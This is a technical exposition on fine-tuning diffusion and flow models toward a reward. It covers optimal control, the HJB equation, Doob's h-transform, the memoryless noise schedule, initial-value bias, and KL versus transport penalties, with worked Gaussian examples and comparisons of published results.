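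Over a full path, the consistency condition contains the value at only two points. At the end, it is the known quantity $\lambda r(x_K)$. At the start, it is a single number for each prompt if the sampler may also reweight its starting noise. A developer can then reach the reward-tilted distribution by training only the sampler and that number, without fitting a network to the values in between. If training succeeds, the log-ratios will contain those values as a result. The drawback, shared with the policy gradient, is that all $K$ steps receive a single error signal. Applying the condition to shorter stretches of the path makes it easier to tell which step went wrong, but each stretch adds an intermediate value that must be estimated.

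## Continuous-time diffusions and the bias from the starting noise

For a chain of Gaussian denoising steps, shifting each mean by $\sigma_k^2\nabla V_k$ is only approximately optimal, because the optimal step is not quite Gaussian. The approximation becomes exact as the step size goes to zero. But smaller steps do not remove the bias from keeping the Gaussian starting distribution. With that start, even an exact solution to the control problem can give a distribution that differs from the reward-tilted one.

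Suppose each step of the base model has length $\delta$, moves the sample by $a_t(x)\,\delta$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_t^2\delta$. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the chain becomes the stochastic differential equation

$$dX_t = a_t(X_t)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t, \qquad a_t = b_t + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t .$$

Here $B_t$ is Brownian motion, whose increments over a time $\delta$ are independent Gaussians of variance $\delta$, and $p_t$ is the density of the base model's state at time $t$. The vector $\nabla\log p_t$, known as the score, points towards denser regions. The term containing it corrects the drift so that the densities $p_t$ are the same at every noise level. The noise level does change how the states at different times are related, and with more noise the finished sample depends less on the vector it started from.

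A pre-trained flow model can run this way without extra training, because the score can be computed directly from its velocity network $b_t$. For the straight-line paths $(1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, the score is $(t\,b_t(x) - x)/(1-t)$.

### The penalty as squared control

Fine-tuning adds a control $u_t(x)$ to the drift, measured in units of the noise:

$$dX_t = \big(a_t(X_t) + \sigma_t u_t(X_t)\big)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t .$$

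Over a step of length $\delta$ the control moves the mean by $\delta\sigma_t u_t$, and the step's variance is $\delta\sigma_t^2$. The KL penalty for the step is therefore $\tfrac12\delta\|u_t\|^2$. Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\text{path})\,\|\,p(\text{path})\big) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_q\int_0^1 \|u_t(X_t)\|^2\,dt ,$$

provided both samplers draw their starting noise from the same distribution. Girsanov's theorem, a standard result about changing the drift of a diffusion, makes the limit rigorous. Both samplers must also use the same $\sigma_t$. A continuous path reveals its own noise level exactly, however short the stretch one looks at, so any change to $\sigma_t$ would make the divergence infinite.

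The fine-tuning problem is now to choose $u$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda r(X_1) - \tfrac12\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2dt\big]$. This is a problem in stochastic optimal control, the theory of how best to steer random systems. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal et al., 2024) uses this theory to treat diffusion and flow models together.

### A nonlinear equation that becomes linear

Let $V_t(x)$ be the best score, net of penalties, that any control can still collect from state $x$ at time $t$. Over a short time $\delta$,

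$$V_t(x) = \max_u\Big\{-\tfrac12\delta\|u\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+\delta}(X_{t+\delta})\big]\Big\}.$$

Now expand the right side to first order in $\delta$. The drift and the control contribute through the gradient of $V$. The noise averages to zero in the first-order term, but its square averages to $\sigma_t^2\delta$ in each coordinate, so it contributes $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\Delta V$, where $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives. Dividing by $\delta$ leaves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time form of the Bellman equation:

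$$\partial_t V + a_t\cdot\nabla V + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\Delta V + \max_u\Big\{\sigma_t\,u\cdot\nabla V - \tfrac12\|u\|^2\Big\} = 0, \qquad V_1 = \lambda r .$$

The maximum is at $u^* = \sigma_t\nabla V_t$ and is worth $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\|\nabla V\|^2$. That squared gradient makes the equation nonlinear. The Cole–Hopf substitution, $h_t = e^{V_t}$, removes it. Since $\Delta h = h\,(\Delta V + \|\nabla V\|^2)$, the squared gradient and the second-derivative term combine into one, and what remains is

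$$\partial_t h + a_t\cdot\nabla h + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\Delta h = 0, \qquad h_1 = e^{\lambda r}.$$

This linear equation contains no control at all. It is the Kolmogorov backward equation of the base diffusion, which describes how the expected value of a final payoff varies with the present state. The payoff here is $e^{\lambda r}$, so $h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(X_1)}\mid X_t = x]$ under the base model, and $V_t = \log h_t$ is the soft value function again. (Domingo-Enrich and colleagues define $V$ as a cost, with the opposite sign.)

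The terms cancel because the control acts along the same directions as the noise and the penalty on it is the KL divergence, which gives $\|\nabla V\|^2$ and $\Delta V$ the same coefficient. *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs* (Wang and Wang, 2026) allows any suitably convex running penalty in place of the squared control. The equation for the value is then fully nonlinear, and no average over the base model's runs solves it. The paper has to describe the value through a coupled pair of stochastic equations, one running forward in time and one backward.

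### Doob's h-transform

Under the optimal control, the diffusion is

$$dX_t = \big(a_t(X_t) + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla V_t(X_t)\big)\,dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t ,$$

so the correction to the drift is the squared noise level times the value gradient. Where the base model adds little noise, even a steep value function hardly moves the sample.

This process is Doob's h-transform, which was known in probability theory long before image models were fine-tuned. It multiplies the probability of each path of the base diffusion up to time $t$ by $h_t(X_t)/h_0(X_0)$. Because $h_t(X_t)$ is the expected payoff given the present state, its average change under the base diffusion is zero, so the weights average to one at every time. By Itô's formula and Girsanov's theorem, the reweighted process is again a diffusion, with the same noise and an extra drift $\sigma_t^2\nabla\log h_t$. The standard use of the transform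 is conditioning. If the payoff is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, the transform produces the process conditioned on that event, such as a Brownian path forced to return to its starting point. With $e^{\lambda r}$ as the payoff, the conditioning is soft, meaning that it rules out no finished sample with a finite reward.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives both derivations, one through the control problem and one through the transform. The second is more useful for what follows because it gives the exact weight of each path.

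### What the starting noise does to the outputs

At $t=1$ the weight on a path is $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}/h_0(X_0)$. Write the joint distribution of the starting noise and the finished sample:

$$p^*(x_0,x_1) = p(x_0)\,p(x_1\mid x_0)\;\frac{e^{\lambda r(x_1)}}{e^{V_0(x_0)}} .$$

The denominator is there because the starting noise keeps its original distribution. Each noise vector must produce the same share of the outputs as before, so the weights on its paths have to sum to one separately. Averaging over the noise, the density of a finished sample is

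$$p(x_1)\,e^{\lambda r(x_1)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-V_0(X_0)}\mid X_1 = x_1\big].$$

The last factor should be constant but usually isn't. It is small for samples from high-value starting noise, so it counteracts the tilt. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the bias. Let the starting noise and the finished sample both be standard Gaussian with correlation 0.8, and let $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$. The reward-tilted distribution is proportional to the standard Gaussian density times $e^x$, so it has mean 1 and variance 1. Given $x_0$, the base model's output is Gaussian with mean $0.8x_0$ and variance $1-0.8^2 = 0.36$. The value at the start is $V_0(x_0) = 0.8x_0 + 0.18$, and the optimal control moves the output mean for that $x_0$ to $0.8x_0 + 0.36$. The starting noise still has mean zero, so the overall output mean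 is 0.36 instead of 1.

That is a little over a third of the intended shift, even though the sampler has no training error. For a general correlation $c$, the output mean is $1-c^2$, the fraction of the output's variance that the starting noise does not determine. At $c=1$ the sampler is a deterministic flow, the denominator cancels the reward exactly, and fine-tuning under this penalty has no effect. Language models do not have this problem because a prompt is a single starting state, with one value of $V_0$.

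In this example, a developer could get the right answer by raising $\lambda$ to $1/0.36$, or about 2.78, but this correction fails for most rewards. Dandapanthula and Boffi work out the bias for the reward $-(x-a)^2$, which favours samples near a target $a$. At $\lambda=1$, the tilted distribution has a mean two thirds of the way from 0 to $a$ and a variance of 0.33. With correlation 0.8, their formulas give the biased sampler a mean only 42% of the way to $a$ and a variance of 0.43. Raising $\lambda$ to 2.78 corrects the mean but lowers the variance to 0.19, so no single value of $\lambda$ corrects both.

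Wang and Wang start from a formulation that keeps the starting noise fixed and optimises only the control. Its solution also has this bias unless the noise schedule removes it.

### Choosing the starting noise as well

One remedy, as in the discrete chain, is to treat the draw of the starting noise as a decision with its own KL penalty. Tang (2024) analyzes this approach rigorously in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* and credits it to *Fine-tuning of continuous-time diffusion models as entropy-regularized control* (Uehara et al., 2024). The best control from a given $x_0$ doesn't depend on how often the sampler starts there, so one can solve the control problem first and choose the starting distribution afterwards. The best starting distribution is again $\nu^*(x_0) = p_0(x_0)\,e^{V_0(x_0)}/Z$, which cancels the denominator in the joint distribution. In the Gaussian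 example, $\nu^*$ has mean 0.8, so the output mean is $0.8\times0.8 + 0.36 = 1$.

Sampling from $\nu^*$ is difficult because it is no longer a simple Gaussian when $V_0$ is a complicated function of a high-dimensional noise vector. Tang describes a second controlled diffusion that draws these samples. Without control, it would end at the base model's noise distribution, and its reward is $V_0$. It can start from a single point to avoid a bias of its own. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this only moves the work to the starting distribution. It requires a learned value function and an auxiliary model, and the developer must solve two control problems instead of one.

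### The memoryless schedule

Their alternative is to leave the starting distribution alone and make it irrelevant. If $X_1$ is independent of $X_0$ under the base model, then $V_0(x_0) = \log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(X_1)}]$ for every $x_0$, and the troublesome factor is a constant. For linear interpolation between noise and data, the memoryless schedule is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2(1-t)}{t} .$$

The noise is infinite at the start, $\sigma_t^2$ falls to 2 at the halfway point, and it vanishes at $t=1$.

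Running the diffusion backwards from a finished sample $x_1$ shows why this works. The reversed process normally has a score term in its drift, but at this noise level the term cancels. The remaining process only shrinks the sample and adds noise, so given $x_1$, the state at time $t$ is Gaussian with mean $t x_1$ and variance $(1-t)^2$. At $t=0$ the mean is zero, so the state is independent of $x_1$.

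The Gaussian example can now be solved in full. Let the data be standard Gaussian, with $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$ as before, and write $S_t = (1-t)^2 + t^2$ for the variance of the state at time $t$. Given $X_t = x$, the finished sample has mean $tx/S_t$ and variance $(1-t)^2/S_t$, so

$$V_t(x) = \frac{t\,x + \tfrac12(1-t)^2}{S_t}, \qquad \nabla V_t = \frac{t}{(1-t)^2+t^2}.$$

At $t=0$ the value is $\tfrac12$ whatever the noise.

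The optimal diffusion also has a matching flow. The control adds $\sigma_t^2\nabla V_t$ to the drift. With a memoryless start, the fine-tuned density at time $t$ is proportional to $p_t e^{V_t}$, so its score has grown by $\nabla V_t$. Turning a diffusion into a flow subtracts $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2$ times the score. Half of the correction survives:

$$\dot x_t = b_t(x_t) + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla V_t(x_t).$$

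In the example, $b_t(x) = (2t-1)x/S_t$ and the correction is $\frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{S_t} = \frac{1-t}{S_t}$. As $t \to 0$, the noise factor $\frac{1-t}{t}$ goes to infinity and the value gradient $\frac{t}{S_t}$ goes to zero, but their product tends to 1. The mean $m_t$ of the flow obeys $\dot m_t = \big((2t-1)m_t + 1 - t\big)/S_t$. This is solved by $m_t = t$, since the numerator is then $2t^2 - 2t + 1 = S_t$ and both sides equal 1. The corrected flow therefore ends at mean 1, and its variance is still 1 because the correction shifts all samples equally.

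### Why this schedule and not another noisy one

Many other schedules also make the output independent of the starting noise, or nearly so. With a constant noise level $\sigma$ and standard Gaussian data, the correlation between the starting noise and the output is $e^{-\pi\sigma^2/4}$, which falls quickly as $\sigma$ grows. The table compares the output means in the linear-reward example. Its last column applies the flow formula above even where the independence it assumes does not hold.

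| Noise level | Correlation of start and end | Output mean, controlled diffusion | Output mean, flow with half the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sigma = 0.53$ | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| $\sigma = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| $\sigma = 2$ | 0.04 | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| memoryless | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A constant noise level of 2 looks good enough here, but the result depends on the scale of the data. Along a direction in which the data have standard deviation 10 instead of 1, the correlation at $\sigma=2$ is still 0.73. In images, the directions of largest variance are coarse properties such as overall brightness, so these would stay most correlated with the starting noise.

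The last column concerns a separate issue, whether the noise level can change after fine-tuning. Most flow models generate without noise, so a developer wants to fine-tune with a diffusion and then deploy a flow. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a family of schedules makes the endpoints independent, but that only $\sigma_t^2 = 2(1-t)/t$ lets the fine-tuned model run at any other noise level and still produce the reward-tilted distribution. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) states that a model trained with any other schedule must also generate with that schedule.

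This is because fine-tuning does not change the distribution of the noisier states that precede a given finished sample. Under the memoryless schedule, that distribution is exactly the noising process from pre-training, so the fine-tuned sampler is the model that pre-training would have produced on data from the reward-tilted distribution. Its velocity and score are therefore related in the usual way, and all the usual samplers work. Under another schedule, the intermediate states have a different distribution, and converting the model would require a separate estimate of its score.

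For diffusion models, the exact schedule is that of the original DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that this sampler is memoryless in the continuous limit. The deterministic DDIM sampler, which has largely replaced it, is not memoryless.

The conversion also gives a way to read the value function off a flow model that contains no randomness. If $\tilde b_t$ is the optimally fine-tuned velocity, then

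$$\nabla V_t(x) = \frac{t}{1-t}\,\big(\tilde b_t(x) - b_t(x)\big).$$

Evaluating each network once gives the value gradient at an intermediate state. As with the log-ratios of a denoising chain, the formula holds only at the optimum. A necessary condition is that the difference between the velocities is the gradient of some function of $x$ at each time, so its integral around any closed loop must be zero. Near $t=1$, the formula is sensitive to errors in the velocities, which it multiplies by 99 at $t=0.99$.

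### The price of very large early noise

An infinite noise level causes no problem in the continuous-time equations, but it leads to errors in simulation. If a simulation takes equal steps of length $\delta$ and begins at $t=\delta$ to avoid dividing by zero, its first step adds noise of variance $\sigma_t^2\delta \approx 2$, however small $\delta$ is, while the drift removes nearly all of the previous state. The state then has variance of about 2, when it should be close to 1. The excess shrinks slowly, with the variance roughly $1 + 1/k$ after $k$ early steps. Smaller steps shorten this phase, but the first few states are always noisier than the network's pre-training inputs at those times.

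The results of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, who offset $\sigma_t$ slightly to avoid the division by zero, show the effect of sampling with this much noise. They report ClipScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. Before fine-tuning, their text-to-image model scored 28.32 without noise and only 24.15 with the memoryless schedule, though the two scores would be equal in exact arithmetic with a perfect network. After fine-tuning on memoryless paths at one reward scale, it scored 31.41 without noise and 30.36 with the memoryless schedule. So the conversion to a noise-free sampler worked well in practice, even though training had to use the poorer paths.

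Papers from 2026 describe the early noise as a serious drawback. Dandapanthula and Boffi call the schedule numerically unstable near $t=0$ and report that practitioners use other schedules instead, which brings the bias back. They add that this bias under-corrects the samples, so it partly offsets the overshoot from crude estimates of the value gradient. Mammadov and colleagues note that a stable simulation needs many small steps, which slow every training run.

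Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, remove the noise. They acknowledge that their deterministic control no longer targets the reward-tilted distribution exactly, but argue that avoiding the extremely large noise at the start makes training converge much faster. Their ImageNet experiments support this only in part. With training on all 50 sampling steps, the deterministic version reached an HPSv2 preference score of 0.290 and the stochastic version 0.279, with the same time per iteration. With training on only the last ten steps, the scores were 0.316 and 0.319 respectively. Restricting training to the late steps helped both versions far more than removing the noise did.

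*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (October 2026) describes the noisy paths as sampling features progressively and considers this an advantage over the flow's deterministic paths.

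## Choosing the penalty when sampling is deterministic

The KL penalty between paths is unusable for a flow model sampled without noise, because the model follows a single path from each initial noise vector. In a diffusion with noise level $\sigma_t$, adding a velocity $u_t$ incurs a penalty of $\|u_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ per unit of time, because the KL divergence measures the change relative to the noise. As the noise shrinks, the penalty for any fixed change grows without limit. At zero noise, the divergence is zero if the base and fine-tuned flows follow the same path from almost every noise vector, and infinite otherwise. A slight improvement then incurs the same penalty as a change that ruins the model, so the penalty cannot guide optimisation.

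The KL divergence between finished samples can still be finite, since two flows may reach overlapping outputs by different routes. But computing it requires the density of each output, which for a flow means integrating the divergence of the velocity field along the whole path. In practice, a developer can convert the flow to a diffusion, fine-tune it under the memoryless schedule and convert it back, which keeps the reward-tilted distribution as the target. The developer can also keep the flow and penalise the added velocity directly, but this changes the target.

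### Penalising the added velocity

The second option leads to a deterministic control problem:

$$\max_u\ \mathbb{E}_{x_0}\Big[\lambda\, r(x_1) - \tfrac12\int_0^1\|u_t(x_t)\|^2dt\Big], \qquad \dot x_t = b_t(x_t) + u_t(x_t).$$

The control $u$ is now an ordinary velocity, with no noise level to scale it. The only randomness is in the draw of $x_0$.

This velocity penalty is the limit of the path KL divergence, rescaled by the noise variance, as the noise vanishes. With constant noise variance $\varepsilon$, the path KL is the velocity penalty divided by $\varepsilon$, so a diffusion needs the reward scale $\lambda/\varepsilon$ to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. Mammadov and colleagues state the limit $\varepsilon\to 0$ formally, relying on earlier proofs by Chen, Georgiou and Pavon. In the Gaussian example with $r(x)=x$, the controlled diffusion moves the output mean by $\lambda(1-e^{-\pi\sigma^2/2})$,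 which falls to zero with the noise. If the reward scale grows as $\lambda/\sigma^2$, the shift tends to $\pi\lambda/2$ instead.

The value of a state under a given control is the reward that the path will reach minus the control cost still to be paid:

$$V^u_t(x) = \lambda\, r(x_1) - \tfrac12\int_t^1\|u_s(x_s)\|^2ds, \qquad x_t = x.$$

Write $V^*$ for the best value over all controls. The same short-step argument as for diffusions gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

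$$\partial_t V^* + \max_u\big\{(b_t+u)\cdot\nabla V^* - \tfrac12\|u\|^2\big\} = 0, \qquad V^*_1 = \lambda r.$$

The maximum is at $u^*_t = \nabla V^*_t$, so the optimal velocity is the base velocity plus the value gradient. *Q-VGM* (2026) applies this correction to $\pi_{0.5}$, a flow model that generates a robot's next movements from noise.

For an optimal flow, the value gradient is therefore $\tilde b_t - b_t$, where $\tilde b_t$ is the fine-tuned velocity. Under the memoryless KL penalty, it was $\frac{t}{1-t}(\tilde b_t - b_t)$. The same two networks give different value gradients under different penalties, so their weights alone do not determine the value function.

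### Why the log-expectation formula disappears

For a diffusion, the substitution $h=e^V$ absorbed the squared gradient into a second-derivative term that came from the noise. Substituting $u^*$ into the deterministic equation leaves

$$\partial_t V^* + b_t\cdot\nabla V^* + \tfrac12\|\nabla V^*\|^2 = 0,$$

and nothing is available to absorb the square.

The formula $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x]$ also gives the wrong value. From a state $x$, the base flow reaches only the endpoint $X_{t,1}(x)$, so the formula reduces to $\lambda\, r(X_{t,1}(x))$, the scaled reward the sample gets without further steering. The correct value is the maximum over endpoints $y$ of $\lambda r(y)$ minus the smallest penalty for steering from $x$ to $y$, so finding it takes a search over endpoints rather than an average over the base model's runs.

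When the reward scale is small, the collapsed formula does give information about the optimal control, although Mammadov and colleagues write that it gives none. In *How to Guide Your Flow*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study the same control problem for steering a model at sampling time without changing its weights. They prove that the gradient of $\lambda\, r(X_{t,1}(x))$ matches the optimal control up to an error of order $\lambda^2$. At any scale, this gradient is also the best control for a sampler that can steer only for one brief moment before the base flow finishes on its own.

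A sampler that applies this greedy control at every moment overcorrects, because it chooses each correction without accounting for later ones. For standard Gaussian data with $r(x)=-(x-a)^2$ and $\lambda=1$, the formulas of Huang and colleagues give an output variance of 0.058 under the optimal control and only 0.002 under the greedy control. The greedy outputs have higher reward, but the control penalty is so much larger that the overall score is worse.

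### Policy iteration

Without a closed formula, a learner can improve the control in rounds. It computes the value function of the current control $\bar u$, takes the gradient $\bar g_t = \nabla V^{\bar u}_t$, and adopts $\bar g$ as the next control. This is policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Mammadov and colleagues justify it with a performance-difference identity. For any other control $w$, started from state $x$ at time $s$,

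$$V^w_s(x) - V^{\bar u}_s(x) = \tfrac12\int_s^1\Big[\|\bar u_t-\bar g_t\|^2 - \|w_t-\bar g_t\|^2\Big]dt,$$

with every term evaluated along the path that $w$ follows.

The proof tracks the old value $V^{\bar u}$ along the new path. Along its own path, this value rises at the rate $\tfrac12\|\bar u\|^2$, since control already spent drops out of the remaining cost. The new path has a velocity that differs by $w-\bar u$, which adds $(w-\bar u)\cdot\bar g$ to the rate. Completing the square turns the total into

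$$\tfrac12\|\bar u-\bar g\|^2 - \tfrac12\|w-\bar g\|^2 + \tfrac12\|w\|^2.$$

Integrating from $s$ to 1 gives $\lambda r(x_1) - V^{\bar u}_s(x)$ on the left side. Moving the integral of $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ to the left side turns $\lambda r(x_1)$ into $V^w_s(x)$, which gives the identity.

Choosing $w=\bar g$ removes the negative term, so the value gets no worse at any state. Improvement stops only when $\bar u=\bar g$, and then $V^{\bar u}$ solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation and the control is optimal.

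In the quadratic example, every round can be worked out by hand, and every objective is a multiple of $-(1+a^2)$. The multiple is 1 for the base flow, which has no control. It falls to 0.50 after the first round, which produces exactly the greedy control of Huang and colleagues, and to 0.28 after the second. The optimum is $1/(1+\pi)$, or about 0.24.

An imperfect update also helps if $w$ is closer to $\bar g$ than $\bar u$ was, on average along the paths of $w$. But a network usually learns $\bar g$ on the paths of the old control $\bar u$, which may not pass through the states that $w$ visits.

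### Moving samples instead of reweighting them

The control problem describes how to steer, but it does not directly say which output distribution comes out. For that, Mammadov and colleagues define the cost of sending a noise vector $x_0$ to an output $y$,

$$c_b(x_0,y) = \min\ \tfrac12\int_0^1\|\dot x_t - b_t(x_t)\|^2dt,$$

where the minimum runs over all paths from $x_0$ to $y$. Following the base flow is free. The penalty on an output distribution $\nu$ is the lowest average cost of matching noise vectors to outputs so that the outputs follow $\nu$. This is an optimal transport problem, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible.

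The usual squared distance was considered as the penalty and rejected. Measuring it from the base model's outputs gives a map that has to run as a second stage after the sampler, and measuring it from the noise ignores what the base model has learned. With $c_b$, the result is again a single flow that starts from the same noise.

Their first proposition shows that the problem splits into a separate one for each noise vector, which goes to

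$$y^*(x_0) = \arg\max_y\,\{\lambda r(y) - c_b(x_0,y)\}.$$

The split works because only the noise distribution is fixed. Where one noise vector goes does not constrain the others, so each should go to its own best endpoint with certainty. A second proposition shows that the transport problem and the control problem have the same optimal value, and an optimal control, if one exists, produces the optimal distribution. The bias from the starting noise does not arise here, because the transport target is defined with the original noise distribution.

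Fine-tuning a flow with either a KL or a transport penalty changes the output that a given noise vector produces. The KL tilt reweights the base model's outputs, so outputs with equal reward keep their relative odds. A transport penalty does not guarantee this, and it can also place samples where the base model has none.

### Reward scales under different penalties

The Gaussian example allows an exact comparison. Let the data be standard Gaussian, with the straight-line flow, $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$. The base flow takes a state $x$ at time $t$ to the output $x/\sqrt{S_t}$, where $S_t=(1-t)^2+t^2$. A push $u_t$ therefore moves the output at the rate $u_t/\sqrt{S_t}$. The cheapest way to move it by a distance $d$ pushes hardest where this factor is largest, and costs

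$$\frac{d^2}{2\int_0^1 dt/S_t} = \frac{d^2}{\pi},$$

since the integral equals $\pi/2$. Each sample maximises $d - d^2/\pi$, so it moves by $\pi/2$. The transport optimum is a Gaussian with mean $\pi/2\approx1.57$ and variance 1, while the KL tilt at the same $\lambda$ has mean 1 and variance 1.

Dividing $\lambda$ by $\pi/2$ would make the two agree only for data with standard deviation 1. The following table shows the results of the same calculation for standard deviation $\sigma$ and includes, for comparison, a penalty of half the squared distance from the base output.

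| Penalty | Cost of shifting all outputs by $d$ | Shift at $\sigma=0.1$ | Shift at $\sigma=1$ | Shift at $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $d^2/2\sigma^2$ | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Added velocity | $d^2/\pi\sigma$ | 0.16 | 1.57 | 15.7 |
| Half squared distance | $d^2/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Image data vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so no single factor converts between the reward scales. The KL penalty is the strictest in directions where the data hardly vary, which lead away from realistic samples. The velocity penalty is more lenient there, but still far stricter than plain distance. Huang and colleagues prove a related result: when the data lie on a smooth surface, the greedy control discards any part of the reward gradient that points off the surface at the predicted endpoint.

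The penalties also differ in how much variety they preserve. With the quadratic reward and standard Gaussian data, both penalties move the mean two thirds of the way to $a$ if $\lambda$ is 1 for KL and $2/\pi$ for transport. The KL tilt then keeps a third of the variance. Transport keeps only a ninth, because it shrinks every sample's distance to the target, and therefore the standard deviation, by a factor of 3. This lower variance gives transport a higher average reward at the same mean, but less diversity.

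### A reward far from the data

Mammadov and colleagues compare the two targets in one dimension, where neither requires training. The base is a standard Gaussian and the reward is a bump of height 1,

$$r(x) = e^{-(x-K)^2/2w^2},\qquad w=2.25,$$

centred $K$ standard deviations from the mean. Both methods use $\lambda=7$. The table gives the expected rewards, with an added column for the KL tilt at $7\pi/2\approx 11$, the conversion from the linear example.

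| Bump centre $K$ | Base | KL, $\lambda=7$ | KL, $\lambda=11$ | Transport, $\lambda=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

They attribute the widening gap at $\lambda=7$ to the difference between moving and reweighting, because there are few samples to reweight where the base model rarely produces any. The added column suggests that most of the gap comes from the reward scale, since transport leads by 0.01 to 0.03 after conversion. This doesn't refute the argument about rare regions, because a model fine-tuned with a KL penalty can never produce samples that the base model cannot. The experiment does not test that case, since a Gaussian base has some density everywhere.

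The two distributions do differ in shape. With the bump at $K=2$, the points 1 and 3 earn equal rewards. The base model's density is 55 times higher at 1 than at 3, and the KL tilt keeps that ratio at every $\lambda$. Under the transport optimum, the ratio is more than 100,000, because samples approach the bump from the left and stop short of its centre. Losing the base model's density ratios matters most when the reward is an unreliable proxy.

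With the bump at $K=5$, transport moves the sample at 0 to about 2.9, but the sample at $-1$ only to about $-0.25$. The gradient is almost zero too far from the bump, so samples there move little. Above $\lambda\approx7.2$ the map becomes discontinuous and sends two nearly identical noise vectors to clearly separate outputs. The value function then has a kink where its gradient is undefined, and no smooth velocity field reproduces the optimum exactly. The propositions on policy iteration assume this does not happen.

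### Learned value gradients and other velocity penalties

The velocity penalty predates the transport interpretation. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, introduced it as a relaxed objective for fine-tuning flow models. Their method, VGG-Flow, trains a second network $g_t(x)$ to predict the value gradient. Differentiating the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation gives the condition that this network has to meet,

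$$\partial_t g_t + (\nabla g_t)^\top(b_t+g_t) + (\nabla b_t)^\top g_t = 0, \qquad g_1=\lambda\nabla r.$$

One loss penalises violations of the equation along sampled paths and another enforces the end condition. A third fits the sampler's added velocity to $g$. To save training time, $g$ starts as the reward gradient at a one-step guess of the finished image, and the network learns only a correction to it.

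Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image flow model, for 400 updates with a predictor of aesthetic ratings as the reward. The base model scored 5.99, Adjoint Matching, the memoryless method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, scored 6.87, and VGG-Flow scored 8.24. The two fine-tuned models had nearly equal diversity. On HPSv2, VGG-Flow had a higher reward than Adjoint Matching (0.386 against 0.359) and higher diversity. These results are good evidence for the method but weak evidence for the penalty, because the runs also used different reward scales and estimated the gradient in different ways. When Liu and colleagues kept the deterministic penalty but computed the gradient by solving backwards along each path, the aesthetic score was 7.52 and the diversity was about half that of VGG-Flow.

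The paper acknowledges that the relaxed objective approximates the KL target well only over a limited range of reward scales. In the linear Gaussian example, the two shifts differ by a factor of $\pi/2$ at every scale, and both go to zero as $\lambda$ does.

Guo and colleagues compute the gradient backwards along sampled paths, in a deterministic version of Adjoint Matching. They start from the reward gradient at the finished sample and integrate

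$$\dot a_t = -(\nabla b_t)^\top a_t, \qquad a_1=\lambda\nabla r(x_1),$$

back towards the noise. The full equation for the gradient of the current control's value has further terms involving $u$. Those terms cancel at the optimum, so the method drops them and needs derivatives of the base velocity only. It then regresses the added velocity onto $a_t$. Stopping the backward pass after the last few sampling steps cut the time per update on the image model FLUX.2-Klein from 345 seconds to 32.

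The squared length in the penalty can also be replaced with any increasing, strictly convex function of it. With the penalty $\|u\|^p/p$, the optimal control still points along the value gradient, but its length is $\|\nabla V\|^{1/(p-1)}$. For $p=4$ this is the cube root, which evens out the control over time. In the linear Gaussian example, the control at either end of the path is 71% of its peak at the halfway point with $p=2$, and 89% with $p=4$. If $p$ is known, the value gradient can still be read from the weights by raising the length of the velocity difference to the power $p-1$.

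### Which rewards are tractable under each penalty

Defining a target is easier than sampling from it. In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) ask which rewards allow provably efficient sampling under each penalty. They study alignment at inference time, where an algorithm can query the base model but does not retrain it, and they assume bounded data and exact scores at every noise level.

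For the KL penalty, their building block is the linear tilt, which reweights the base distribution by $e^{\langle v,x\rangle}$ for a fixed vector $v$. Earlier work by the same authors shows how to sample from it efficiently. They extend this to rewards $f(Ax)$, where $f$ is convex and cannot change too steeply, and $A$ reduces $x$ to $k$ coordinates. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes. With $m$ well-chosen planes $\ell_i$, the function

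$$G = 1+\log\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\ell_i}$$

lies above $f$ by at most $1+\log m$. Tilting by $G$ gives a mixture of linear tilts, so the algorithm samples from that mixture and accepts each draw with probability $e^{f-G}$. The number of planes grows exponentially with $k$, but the running time is only polynomial in the full dimension.

The construction cannot work for concave rewards, because the logarithm of a sum of such exponentials is always convex. For some base distributions, no method can sample efficiently from the KL tilt even when the reward is a negative quadratic in a single direction, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. Such a reward might only penalise the distance between one linear measurement of the sample and a given number.

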